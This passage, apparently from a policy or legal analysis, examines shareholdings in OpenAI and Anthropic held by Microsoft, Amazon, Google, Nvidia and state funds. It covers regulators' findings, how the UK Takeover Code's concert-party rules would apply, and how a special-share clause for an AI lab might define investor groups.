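SoftBank agreed to pay in three instalments between April and October 2026, and Amazon agreed to pay $15 billion first and the other $35 billion once certain conditions were met. OpenAI issues new shares for each payment, which reduces everyone else's percentage. Once all $122 billion has arrived, the new shares will make up 122 / 852 = 14.3% of the company, and a holder that bought none of them will keep 85.7% of its former percentage. The estimates below apply that calculation to the stakes from before the round.

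| Holder | Last dated figure | Estimate once the March round is fully paid |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 24%, September 2026 | 23.1% |
| OpenAI Foundation | 26%, October 2025 | 22.3% |
| SoftBank | 11%, December 2025 | 12.9% |
| Amazon | $50 billion committed, February 2026 | 5.9% |
| Nvidia | $30 billion committed, February 2026 | 3.5% |
| MGX | No public percentage | Unknown |

Amazon would hold only about 1.8% if it never invested more than its first $15 billion. Nvidia's estimate leaves out a smaller purchase in October 2024.

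On 6 November 2026 OpenAI received the first $11 billion of another round, this time at a pre-money valuation of $1.25 trillion. Journal du Net's *OpenAI lève 11 milliards de dollars pour une valorisation de 1 250 milliards* (2026) names SoftBank and MGX among the buyers. Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, citing CNBC, puts the whole round at $15 billion. A round of that size would make the new shares about 1.2% of the company and reduce Microsoft's stake from 23.1% to 22.9%. The first $11 billion buys less than 0.9%, split between MGX and several other investors, so MGX can have gained very little from it.

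More dilution is likely. SmartAsset cites reporting that OpenAI expects to spend nearly $280 billion more than it takes in from 2026 through 2030. If it raised all of that by selling shares at the November price, the new shares would make up 18% of the company and Microsoft's stake would fall from 23.1% to 18.9%. OpenAI would probably borrow some of the money, so Microsoft's stake should fall by less than that.

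A stock market listing may bring better figures. OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had confidentially filed a draft registration statement with the SEC (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*), but it had not decided on timing. Interfax-Ukraine gives 2027 as the expected date. In the public version, OpenAI would have to name each holder of more than 5%, which would include Microsoft and SoftBank, and Amazon if it has paid in full, but probably not Nvidia or MGX.

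### Suppliers that are also shareholders

OpenAI agreed in October 2025 to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. An April 2026 agreement lets it use other cloud providers but requires it to keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a cap. TechCrunch reported that the share is 20%, but neither company has confirmed this. Microsoft has a licence to use OpenAI's technology until 2032.

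Microsoft recorded $10 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the quarter to 30 September 2026, about 11% of its total (Bishop 2026, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*). Interfax-Ukraine puts OpenAI's own revenue in the same quarter at about $10 billion. OpenAI's revenue was therefore roughly equal to what Microsoft earned from it, and OpenAI needed investors' money to cover its other costs.

Microsoft has a large interest in OpenAI as a shareholder as well as a cloud supplier. OpenAI's valuation rose by about $398 billion between the March and November rounds, and Microsoft's 24% share of that increase is roughly $95 billion. Microsoft cannot easily sell its shares at that price, and a private valuation can fall quickly. Still, anyone who argues that Microsoft would damage OpenAI to sell more cloud services has to explain why it would risk so much of its own wealth.

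When the companies announced Amazon's investment in February 2026, OpenAI also agreed to spend a further $100 billion with Amazon's cloud business over eight years. In September 2025, Nvidia had signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in stages as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems. Nvidia's $30 billion commitment followed five months later. According to Journal du Net, Nvidia puts OpenAI's current and planned commitments at about 12 gigawatts of computing capacity, measured by electricity use.

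If an investment is conditional on the lab buying from the investor, the lab has less freedom to change supplier. The Takeover Code would still not apply to the arrangement, because it is between the company and one shareholder. Each supplier would also usually prefer OpenAI to spend less with its rivals. Microsoft lost its exclusive position partly because OpenAI wanted to buy from others.

### Requests not to fund rivals

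In October 2024 the Financial Times and Reuters reported that OpenAI had asked investors in that month's funding round not to back five competitors, including Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. Musk, who was already suing OpenAI, argued that this was an illegal boycott and asked a federal court in California for an immediate order against it. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused in March 2025 because Musk had not met the high standard for such an order. She did not finally decide whether OpenAI had made the requests or whether they would have been lawful.

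OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has denied that there was a general ban. He said OpenAI had warned investors with continuing access to its confidential information that they would lose that access if they made more than a passive investment in a competitor.

On either account, the investors would not have become a concert party. A promise to OpenAI not to invest in xAI concerns another company and gives nobody more votes in OpenAI. Whatever OpenAI asked for, it did not get exclusive backers, since Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have also invested in Anthropic.

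### Microsoft and the CMA

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began investigating Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in December 2023, after OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman and took him back within days. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) records its decision of 5 March 2025 that it had no power to review the partnership.

Timing was part of the reason. The CMA believed that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since its first investment of $1 billion in 2019, and Microsoft accepted this. Gaining material influence can count as a merger, but the CMA generally has only four months to refer a completed merger for a full investigation. It had not looked into the 2019 deal because the industry was young and OpenAI sold nothing in Britain. By 2023 it could act only if Microsoft's influence had since grown into de facto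 control.

Microsoft had few formal rights. By early 2025 it had invested more than $13 billion, but it could vote only on the matters that usually protect financial investors. It had never used an early right to appoint a director of the nonprofit. After the events of November 2023 it gained the right to send a non-voting observer to the nonprofit's board, which it gave up in July 2024.

Microsoft's practical influence was much greater. Internal documents showed regular contact between the two companies' senior managers, and the CMA found that Microsoft had used its position as the largest funder to exert considerable influence over OpenAI's commercial policy. As OpenAI's exclusive supplier of computing power, Microsoft could also put it under significant pressure. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology was exclusive too, with some exceptions. In 2023 OpenAI discussed with Microsoft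 a plan to work with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The plan did not go ahead, but the CMA removed many details from the published decision, so outsiders cannot tell how far Microsoft was responsible.

During the CMA's investigation, OpenAI first said that Microsoft did not even have material influence over it. It later described Microsoft's hold over five critical inputs and gave examples of how Microsoft had used that hold. By then the two companies were renegotiating their agreements, so OpenAI had a reason to stress its dependence, whereas earlier it had a reason to play it down. The CMA did not rely on either account alone, because it had the internal documents.

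The CMA examined Altman's return to OpenAI and concluded that Microsoft was "an influential actor, rather than a driver of these events". Microsoft had less than an hour's notice of his dismissal. It then hired Altman and offered jobs to OpenAI's staff, and without that support he might not have returned. But pressure from OpenAI's employees, most of whom had threatened to resign, also mattered. Microsoft commented on the new board through Altman but did not have the final say.

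The CMA found that Microsoft had a "high degree of material influence" over OpenAI but did not control it. OpenAI had acted against Microsoft's wishes on some matters, including finding other suppliers of computing power. In January 2025, six weeks before the decision, Microsoft replaced its exclusive right to supply new capacity with a right of first refusal. Microsoft remained the only supplier for the service through which other businesses build OpenAI's models into their products. The CMA said it gave particular weight to these recent changes, so the result might have been different a few months earlier.

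On the CMA's analysis, Microsoft did not control OpenAI, although Infobae, following TechCrunch, describes it as having given up control in October 2025. Microsoft's stake has fallen below the 25% that usually establishes material influence by itself, but the CMA's finding did not depend on a percentage of votes.

In its decision, the CMA counted OpenAI's new investors, including Thrive Capital, SoftBank and Nvidia, as evidence that OpenAI depended less on Microsoft. That makes sense for judging whether one investor is in charge, but it makes a lab with four supplier-shareholders look more independent than a lab with one, even if the four want the same thing. The CMA was not asked to consider whether Microsoft and Nvidia might act together, and nothing in the published decision suggests that they did.

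### How close anyone is to 30%

If OpenAI were a UK listed company and every percentage in the table were a percentage of votes, Microsoft would have come closest to the Code's 30% threshold in October 2025, when it had 27%. At 24%, it would have to buy another 6% to reach the threshold, which would cost $75 billion at the November valuation. It would then have to offer about $875 billion in cash for the other 70%. That is more than two years of Microsoft's revenue, which was $92.3 billion in the September quarter.

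Microsoft could avoid the offer by buying new shares from OpenAI with the approval of independent shareholders. It has instead let its percentage fall as others invested. Under the Panel's pre-2023 threshold of 20%, Microsoft would have counted as acting in concert with OpenAI, which would have mattered if OpenAI had bid for a company in which Microsoft also owned shares. Neither Microsoft nor SoftBank reaches the current 30% threshold.

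The Foundation's economic stake is below 30%, but it chooses the whole board. Control under the Code depends on voting rights, so the Panel would have to decide how to count shares whose main power is to appoint directors. If it decided that they carried most of the votes, the Foundation would control OpenAI for the Code's purposes, and other large holders would have a good argument for being released from any presumption based on their own stakes.

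None of Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia owns 30% of another, so the ownership presumptions do not treat them as acting in concert. If they reached an understanding to obtain control of OpenAI, their holdings would be counted together, at about 32.5%, above the 30% threshold. They would have to bid only if they reached the understanding before the March round took their combined holding past 30%, or if one of them bought more shares.

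Delaware's control-group rule, which does apply to OpenAI, requires at least 33.3% of the votes, so the three suppliers would fall just short even if they agreed to act together.

### Stargate and its partners

Stargate is the most visible link between OpenAI's shareholders. OpenAI announced it in January 2025 as a new company that would initially invest $100 billion in American data centres for OpenAI's use. The CMA lists SoftBank, MGX and the cloud company Oracle as its first equity funders besides OpenAI. SoftBank and MGX, which both own shares in OpenAI, are therefore also partners in a business whose only purpose is to serve OpenAI.

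The equity presumption would treat two partners as acting in concert if each had at least 30% of the venture. Four equal partners would have 25% each, so it would not apply to any of them. If SoftBank and MGX both reached 30%, the Panel would start by presuming that they were acting in concert and would combine SoftBank's 12.9% with whatever MGX holds. It would then probably drop the presumption, as it would for other joint venture partners.

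The case for a release is weaker than usual, because Stargate, like the data centres in the Example Lab case, serves the company whose shares are in question. But even without a release, SoftBank and MGX would together remain well below 30% unless MGX owned more than 17% of OpenAI, so the presumption would have no immediate effect.

The joint venture may also matter less than its name suggests, because much of the construction is under a contract between OpenAI and Oracle. UA.News' *Oracle says contract with OpenAI is fully funded* reports that the two companies plan 4.5 gigawatts of data centres beyond the first Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Oracle has raised about $20 billion to pay for its expansion. A supplier that has borrowed heavily to serve one customer may try hard to influence it, but the Code would not count Oracle unless it owned shares.

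### If OpenAI floated

The presumption that a private company's shareholders are acting in concert when it floats would have the largest effect. Ordinary funds such as T. Rowe Price, which joined the November round, should have little difficulty persuading the Panel to release them from it.

Microsoft would find it harder to be excluded from the concert party. The CMA's decision describes regular contact with OpenAI's senior managers and a high degree of influence over its policy, and the Panel could conclude from this that Microsoft belongs to a core group. SoftBank might have a similar problem because it is a large investor in several rounds and a partner in Stargate. The Foundation would almost certainly remain in the concert party because it appoints the directors.

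| Holders counted together | Combined stake | What would join them |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia | 32.5% | Proof of an understanding about control |
| SoftBank and MGX | 12.9% plus MGX's stake | At least 30% of Stargate each, unless released |
| Foundation and Microsoft | About 45% | The flotation presumption |
| Foundation, Microsoft and SoftBank | About 58% | The flotation presumption |

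These figures leave out the new shares that a flotation would create. If the group consisted only of the Foundation and Microsoft, neither could normally buy more shares without having to bid for the rest of the company. If the Panel added SoftBank, the group would have more than 50%, and any member could normally buy shares without a bid until its own stake reached 30%. Adding SoftBank would therefore leave Microsoft freer to increase its holding.

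### Investors from one state

The Code applies most clearly to two funds owned by the same government. Nairametrics, citing Bloomberg, reports that "a group of investors from the United Arab Emirates" joined the November round. MGX is an investor from Abu Dhabi, one of the seven emirates, and its founding partners were the government's sovereign fund Mubadala and the AI company G42. If the group included another body owned by Abu Dhabi, the Panel would presume that it and MGX were acting in concert.

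The Takeover Panel's published reasoning does not settle how to treat an investor from another emirate. Each emirate has its own government and owns its own companies, while the federal government owns others and is the majority owner of e&, the company in the Vodafone case. If e& and MGX both held shares in OpenAI, the question would be whether a federation and one of its members count as one state or two. The Panel would probably look at who could direct each investor, since it already treats a state's bodies separately if they are run independently.

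The answer would barely affect the 30% test, because the Emirati stakes are probably small. Besides holding shares in OpenAI, Abu Dhabi funds Stargate and is a customer. Habertürk's *OpenAI'ın değeri 1,25 trilyon dolar oldu* (2026) reports that in the week before the November funding, OpenAI signed a multi-year agreement with G42 and ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company, to use its models in ADNOC's operations. The models will run on computing infrastructure in the Emirates. A government worried about Abu Dhabi's influence would learn more from that contract than from OpenAI's share register.

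## Anthropic: Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and state funds

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and its prospectus gives firmer figures for its largest investors than OpenAI has published. Amazon and Google, which both rent computing power to Anthropic, together own 28% of it but have no ordinary votes. Microsoft, Nvidia and several state funds have smaller stakes. None of these investors alone is near the Takeover Code's 30% threshold, so any influence they have over Anthropic probably comes from their contracts.

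### Who owns what

According to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the final prospectus shows Amazon owning 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%. Two days earlier, Anthropic had projected 14.7% and 13.7%. Both figures fell because Anthropic sold about 980 million shares to the public instead of 825 million. Google's also fell because its latest $10 billion bought fewer shares at the final price of $83 than at the $74 Anthropic had assumed.

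Microsoft and Nvidia do not appear among the large holders. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* reports that Anthropic does not individually name investors that hold less than 5% and are not selling shares in the offering. Both companies bought shares in a $26 billion private placement alongside the listing, as did Google, the chip companies AMD, Broadcom and Micron, and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) puts Google's and Nvidia's purchases at $10 billion each, which leaves $6 billion for the other five. At the offer price Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion, so Nvidia bought about 0.9% of the company and Microsoft at most 0.55%, on top of what they already held.

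The state funds' stakes are harder to measure. Asianet Newsable, citing Bloomberg, reports that GIC, which manages Singapore's reserves, has invested more than $4.5 billion in Anthropic since 2025. That sum would buy 0.4% at the offer price, but GIC paid less for its earlier shares, so it must own more. When Anthropic announced a $30 billion funding round in February 2026, it named GIC as one of two leaders and Abu Dhabi's MGX as a co-leader. It also listed the Qatar Investment Authority and Temasek, Singapore's other large state investor.

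| Holder | Economic stake | Date of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6% | 19 November 2026 |
| Google | 13.4% | 19 November 2026 |
| Nvidia | Under 5% | November 2026 |
| Microsoft | Under 5% | November 2026 |
| GIC | Under 5%; over $4.5 billion invested | November 2026 |
| MGX, Qatar Investment Authority, Temasek | No public percentage | Named as investors, February 2026 |

Under the Code, the Panel would initially presume that GIC and Temasek were acting in concert because the same state owns both. They have separate boards and mandates, so Singapore would have a reasonable case for treating them as independent. Even if that case failed, their combined stake would almost certainly be below 10%.

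A cap copied from Britain's newspaper rules might not restrict the four state funds either, because each could use the exception for small stakes in listed companies.

### Five classes of share

The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement it filed on 26 October, describes an unusual share structure that separates the rights to share in profits, vote on general matters and choose directors.

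| Class | Holders | Votes on general matters | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public, founders and most other investors | 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% | No |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | None, but elects most of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | No |

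Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to keep the company to its public purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the Trust is meant to have five trustees with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security and no financial interest in the company. Its single share lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The founders decide the other three seats through their majority of the general votes.

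Amazon and Google therefore cannot elect anyone to the board, whether they act separately or together. An investor can still obtain a seat by contract. An unsigned compilation, *anthropic follow the money*, says that Amazon has no board seat and that Google has neither a seat nor an observer. It is a weak source on this point, since a single clause in a private agreement could give either company such rights.

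Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the registration statement as letting Anthropic's founders and employees together override the Trust. He expects the founders to run the company until enough of them leave, after which the Trust would take over. On that reading, the Trust only partly limits the founders' power, and outside investors have almost none.

If Anthropic were subject to the Takeover Code, the founders would be the easiest concert party to identify. They set up a company to hold 50.1% of the votes, and each continuing founder has one vote on how to use them, so they have an explicit agreement to keep control. On 30 September 2026 they also held about 1.7 billion Class A shares and options between them, nearly 13% of the company. Together with the votes held through their company, their total could be as high as 61%. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on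 Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that two charities have also given the chief executive, Dario Amodei, permanent authority to vote their shares.

Any other investor would need about 60% of all Class A shares to reach 30% of the general votes. Even if the Panel added Amazon and Google to the founders' group when the company floated, the group's percentage of the votes would not change, because Class N shares carry no votes.

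### When the missing votes return

A Class N share generally becomes a voting Class A share when its holder sells it to an unaffiliated third party. Class N makes up about 43% of Anthropic's shares and Class A the other 57%. If a state fund bought Amazon's entire stake, Class A would grow to about 71% of the shares, and the fund would hold a fifth of Class A. The fund would have about 10% of the general votes, while Amazon has none with the same shares.

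The Tech Portal reports that holders of more than 0.5% may not sell for up to 365 days, so Amazon could not sell its stake at once. The founders would also keep their 50.1% after a sale. But a government that had judged Amazon's stake harmless because it carried no votes would have to reassess it when somebody else bought it.

The exception for votes that the law requires could also matter to Amazon and Google. Under Delaware law, even shares that normally have no votes generally get a separate class vote on changes to the certificate of incorporation that would damage their rights. Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026) puts Amazon's share of Class N at 33.9% and Google's at 31.6%, before the final pricing. Neither could decide a class vote alone, but together they would have 65.5%.

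Anthropic has a small version of the problem at Example Lab. If it wanted to stop Class N shares from gaining votes when sold, for example, it would probably need the class's approval, and Amazon and Google could block the change by both voting against it. They would not need an agreement to do so, since each company's shares would be worth less if buyers could no longer get votes. Even an agreement would probably not make them a concert party under the Takeover Code, because blocking the change would not give them control of Anthropic.

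### Caps that limit shares but not money

Contracts limit how much of Anthropic Amazon and Google can own. Amazon bought much of its stake through convertible notes, which it can exchange for shares at about $2.09 or $5.05 each, depending on the year of the loan. It may convert them only while its stake stays at or below 12%. Lichtenberg reports that converting all of them would raise its stake to 23.6%.

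Amazon already owns 14.6%, which is hard to reconcile with a 12% cap. The most likely explanation is that the contract counts shares differently from the table in the prospectus, or leaves out some shares that Amazon received by other means. According to Infobae's account of the filing, Anthropic also reported that Amazon had "chosen not to waive" the cap, which suggests that the cap protects Amazon and that Amazon could lift it. At Rolls-Royce, by contrast, a foreign shareholder that wants more than 15% needs the directors and the government to change the rule.

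Google's stake in Anthropic is capped at 14.99%. A limit of about 15% existed before the listing. Fortune's *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (2026) reported in June that court documents showed a stake of about 14% and a 15% cap. The figure may be related to competition law, since the CMA has rarely found material influence below 15%.

Google had promised up to $30 billion more before the listing, and the private placement used $10 billion of that. If it invested the remaining $20 billion in new shares at $83, it would receive about 241 million of them, and its stake would rise to about 14.9%. That is just below the ceiling, but the same investment at a lower share price would take it over.

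EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) explains that, if Google's placement purchase would have taken it past its ownership threshold, Google would have received fewer shares and lent Anthropic the rest of the money. The threshold therefore limits Google's shareholding, but Google may have just as much at stake through a loan. Amazon's unconverted notes are a larger example. Lichtenberg values the shares they would convert into at about $128 billion at the offer price, and none of those shares counts towards Amazon's 14.6%.

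Under the Code, Amazon and Google would each remain below the 30% equity presumption even after full conversion. Amazon would have 23.6%, and Google's stake would fall to about 12% as the total number of shares rose. Together they would own nearly 36% of Anthropic, but the presumption would still apply to each company separately.

### The November 2025 agreement

Unlike Amazon and Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced their investments in Anthropic together. Under the agreement of 18 November 2025, Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft's Azure cloud, running on Nvidia's chips, and could contract for more, up to one gigawatt. Nvidia promised to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion.

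Microsoft's and Nvidia's investments could pay for half of Anthropic's initial commitment. Microsoft would also spend some of what it received on Nvidia's chips. Each of the three companies had a reason to want the other two to sign, which makes this a clearer case of cooperation than one in which investors only buy shares in the same funding round.

Whether the companies were acting in concert under the Code would still depend on what they were cooperating to achieve. Even if Microsoft and Nvidia had bought no shares, the rest of the agreement would make sense, because Anthropic would gain computing capacity, Microsoft would gain a large customer, and Nvidia would sell chips to a lab that had also relied on chips designed by Google and Amazon. At Rangers, the plan would have had no purpose without the shares, because its object was to replace the board.

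The size and type of the stakes support the commercial explanation. Microsoft and Nvidia each own less than 5%, and the shares they bought in the 2026 placement carry no votes. An investor seeking control would normally want votes, or at least a right to appoint directors. The announcement described no arrangement giving either company a say over the other's shares.

The Panel would have something to investigate if Microsoft and Nvidia had privately agreed how much each would buy so that neither crossed a threshold, or had asked for a joint veto over Anthropic's choice of suppliers. Even then, their combined stake would be below 10%, so a finding that they acted in concert would not require them to do anything.

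US disclosure rules for investor groups are wider, but they cover only voting securities, so Microsoft and Nvidia could agree openly to buy Class N shares without having to file as a group for them.

The $26 billion placement repeated the pattern with more suppliers. Its buyers design chips, manufacture them, make memory and rent out data centres. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026), the purchases depended on the stock market listing going ahead. All seven buyers had a similar interest in Anthropic having money to spend on computing, but they bought at the public offer price and together took only about 2.4% of the company.

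### Links outside Anthropic

Some of Anthropic's shareholders are also partners in building data centres. In September 2024, Microsoft, MGX and the fund manager BlackRock helped found an investment partnership now called the AI Infrastructure Partnership. Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company xAI joined in March 2025. The partnership aimed to raise $30 billion of equity and invest up to $100 billion including debt.

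The equity presumption would link two partners only if each held 30% of the partnership, or $9 billion at the $30 billion target. The partners have not published their percentages, but they set out to raise money from many investors, so it is unlikely that several of them reached 30%.

If Microsoft and MGX had both done so, the Panel would presume that they were acting in concert and add their shares in Anthropic together, but the total would probably be below 10%. The Panel would also have more reason to release them from the presumption than it would have had at Stargate, because this partnership serves the market as a whole and its members back competing labs, including xAI.

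Suppliers can also own shares in each other, or give customers the right to buy their shares. In October 2025 AMD gave OpenAI a warrant over up to 160 million AMD shares, about 10% of the company, which OpenAI earns as it installs AMD's chips and meets other conditions. AMD then bought shares in Anthropic, so a rival of Anthropic may become one of the largest owners of an Anthropic shareholder. The link would not count under the Code, because 10% is well below 30% and AMD's stake in Anthropic is tiny.

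| Link | Percentage to test | Against 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's equity in Anthropic | 14.6%, or 23.6% with all notes converted | Below |
| Google's equity in Anthropic | 13.4% | Below |
| Microsoft and Nvidia, if they acted in concert | Under 10% of equity | Below |
| Microsoft, MGX or Nvidia in the data-centre partnership | Not public | Probably below |
| OpenAI in AMD, with its full warrant | About 10% | Below |
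| Founders' company in Anthropic | 50.1% of votes | Above |

Under the "any stake" test in Britain's newspaper law, Norway would count as holding 28% of Anthropic, excluding any direct stake, because its sovereign wealth fund has small stakes in Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet.

### What the competition authorities found

In 2024 the CMA examined Anthropic's partnerships with its main cloud partners, Amazon and Google, and did not open a full investigation into either. On 27 September it decided that it could not review the Amazon partnership, because Anthropic's British turnover did not exceed £70 million and the two companies' combined share of any relevant supply was too small. It therefore did not have to decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic. On 19 November it decided that Google's partnership had not given Google material influence over Anthropic.

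The first decision would probably be different on today's figures. Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the nine months to 30 September 2026, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). If only 1% of that came from Britain, British revenue would be $332 million, well above the threshold, which has since risen to £100 million. The CMA would still need a new event to review, such as a further investment that increased Amazon's influence.

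The decision on Google is more relevant to small shareholdings because it was based on influence rather than size. Four months later, the CMA reached the opposite conclusion about Microsoft's influence over OpenAI. One difference was that OpenAI had depended on a single exclusive supplier of computing power, while Anthropic already bought from both Amazon and Google.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, used its power to demand company documents to study these partnerships. Its staff published a report in January 2025 on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Their findings went well beyond the investors' percentages:

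- The cloud companies had significant rights to equity and revenue. Some agreements also gave them rights to be consulted, a degree of control over certain decisions, or exclusivity.
- They could receive sensitive technical and business information that was not available to others.
- The labs had to spend a large part of the money invested in them on the investor's own cloud services.

The staff warned that such terms could make it harder for a lab to change supplier, but they did not find that any partnership was illegal. They also explained how a non-voting stake can come with influence. A company with a right to be consulted can put its case before the lab decides, whereas an ordinary shareholder often learns of the decision afterwards. Consultation is weaker than a veto, however, and a lab with other suppliers can ignore the advice.

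Lina Khan, who opened the FTC's inquiry when she chaired the agency, told Axios in the week of the listing that the stakes in Anthropic create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators, Lichtenberg reports.

### Influence through computing supply

Anthropic disclosed $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, almost all for computing, in a filing of 10 November 2026, Observer reports. Of that, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to 30 September 2027. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year at that rate, so the payments due that year would exceed current annualised revenue, before counting staff costs.

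Anthropic has to pay Google at least $121.3 billion between April 2026 and July 2033, and Amazon at least $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. These obligations limit its freedom to switch suppliers, because it would still owe the money while paying a new one.

Amazon and Google also help sell Anthropic's models. Customers who bought through the cloud companies' marketplaces, including Microsoft's, accounted for about 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The share was 11% in 2023 and 47% in 2025, according to EconoTimes. The cloud companies bill these customers, collect the payments and keep a fee. Anthropic says this lets them see its prices and commercial terms. In its filing, it describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as companies that "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors".

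Broadcom has a small shareholding in Anthropic but an unusually close financial relationship with it. Rijo reports that, under an agreement effective from 31 March 2026, Broadcom accepts up to $42 billion of notes instead of cash for chips it leases to an Anthropic subsidiary. Interest is 9% a year, added to the debt each quarter, and rises to 13% during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". A $1 billion note left unpaid for five years would grow to $1.56 billion at the lower rate and $1.90 billion at the higher one. A lender in Broadcom's position may gain a great deal of bargaining power if the lab needs it to overlook a breach, and rules on shareholdings would not count that power.

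Google's and Amazon's promised money also arrives in stages. Google can link its funding to Anthropic's revenue, while Amazon's depends partly on computing capacity. Anthropic redacted the targets and some of the prices in the published contracts, so outsiders cannot tell whether missing a target would be a minor inconvenience or leave Anthropic short of money.

There are good reasons not to treat all this as control. A supplier under contract has to deliver, so it cannot simply switch off the lab's chips because it dislikes a decision. Anthropic had $131.8 billion of cash and short-term investments on 30 September 2026, enough to pay the next year's commitments without raising more from investors. It can also make several suppliers compete for its business, which OpenAI could not easily do before 2025.

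Suppliers have the most power when the lab needs something not yet in a contract. If chips are scarce, a supplier can decide who receives new capacity first, and Anthropic warns investors that the cloud companies may favour their own needs or those of other labs they have invested in. A lab whose next model depends on an early delivery may then accept a condition it would have rejected a year before, even without an explicit threat.

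Like Microsoft at OpenAI, Amazon has a financial reason for restraint. A 10% fall in Anthropic's value from the offer price would cost Amazon about $16 billion, more than a year of Anthropic's minimum payments to it. Nvidia, which owns less than 5%, would lose less than $5.5 billion, and a supplier without shares would lose nothing directly. Percentage thresholds focus on the largest shareholders, but a supplier with a very small stake may have less to lose from pressuring the lab. The argument is weaker for Google, because its Gemini models compete with Anthropic's and might gain customers if Anthropic fell behind.

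The Long-Term Benefit Trust would not remove this kind of pressure. If Anthropic needed more chips from Google to finish training a model, the four directors whom the Trust elects would face the same shortage as the three whom the founders elect.

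## Writing the clause for a special share in an AI company

A special share for Example Lab would protect a clause in the lab's articles. The clause would limit the votes that one investor or group can cast, define what counts as a group, and state what happens when a group exceeds the limit. The definition is the hardest part to write, because it must cover suppliers that jointly pressure the lab through their contracts without catching pension funds that merely talk to each other.

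### Borrowing the Takeover Code's definition

The simplest option is to use the Code's definition of acting in concert. London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG) did this after it bought the financial data company Refinitiv with its own shares in 2021. The sellers were Thomson Reuters and a group led by the investment firm Blackstone, which included affiliates of Singapore's GIC and Canada's public pension investor. LSEG's *Proposed all share acquisition of Refinitiv* said the sellers would hold about 37% of the economic interest in LSEG but less than 30% of the votes.

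To achieve that, LSEG gave the sellers some shares with one-tenth of a vote each, so that they would end up with up to 36.7% of the shares and 29% of the votes (LSEG, 2020). A holder could swap these limited-voting shares for ordinary ones unless the board reasonably believed that the swap would force a mandatory offer or take the holder and its concert party past 29% of the ordinary shares. The limit rose to 29.9% if the Takeover Panel confirmed that none of LSEG's directors was in the concert party. The lower figure probably left room for shares the directors owned.

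LSEG's *Articles of Association* (2021) use the Takeover Code's definition of "acting in concert", "as applied by the Takeover Panel". The government had no special share in LSEG, and the last limited-voting shares became ordinary shares in March 2024 (LSEG, *Conversion of Limited-Voting Ordinary Shares*, 2024).

A definition of this kind is short, and it brings in the Code's ten presumptions, the Panel's practice on state funds and decades of rulings that takeover lawyers already know. LSEG could also ask the Panel for an answer, because the Code applies to it. Example Lab could not count on getting an answer from the Panel while it remained private. It could appoint an independent adjudicator, such as a retired takeover lawyer, to decide as the Panel would. But the adjudicator would not have the Panel's statutory power to demand documents, and the Panel might never have proved its case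 at Rangers without the broker's emails.

A clause that uses the Code's definition also adopts its purpose test. This suited LSEG because its clause existed to keep the sellers below the Code's 30% threshold. If Example Lab set its limit at 15%, as Rolls-Royce and BAE Systems do, its two cloud providers could agree to vote their 21% together but never to approach 30%. They would be well over the lab's limit but might still not be acting in concert under that definition.

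### Replacing the aim of control

The purpose test could simply come out. Illustrative wording:

> Investors act in concert if they have an agreement or understanding, formal or informal, about using their votes or contracts to influence the company.

This wording would cover cloud providers that agree to oppose the lab's plan for its own data centres, and three suppliers that jointly threaten to raise their prices. Unfortunately, it would also cover two pension funds that agree to ask for more safety tests, and every investor who has promised in a shareholders' agreement to vote for somebody else's board candidate.

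A better clause would replace control with a short list of subjects, such as the choice of chip and cloud suppliers, access to unreleased models, security, and who appoints most of the board. The pension funds could then campaign together for more tests. But the list will go out of date as the technology changes, and the lab would need both a special resolution and the government's consent to amend it.

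### Which relationships should raise a presumption

A presumption that one state's funds act together is the easiest to justify. The Panel already applies such a presumption, and an independent fund should have documents to prove its independence. The clause should say whether a federation and its members count as one state, since the Code leaves that unclear for investors from the United Arab Emirates. Treating them as one state and letting them rebut the presumption would be simpler than asking an adjudicator to study each country's constitution.

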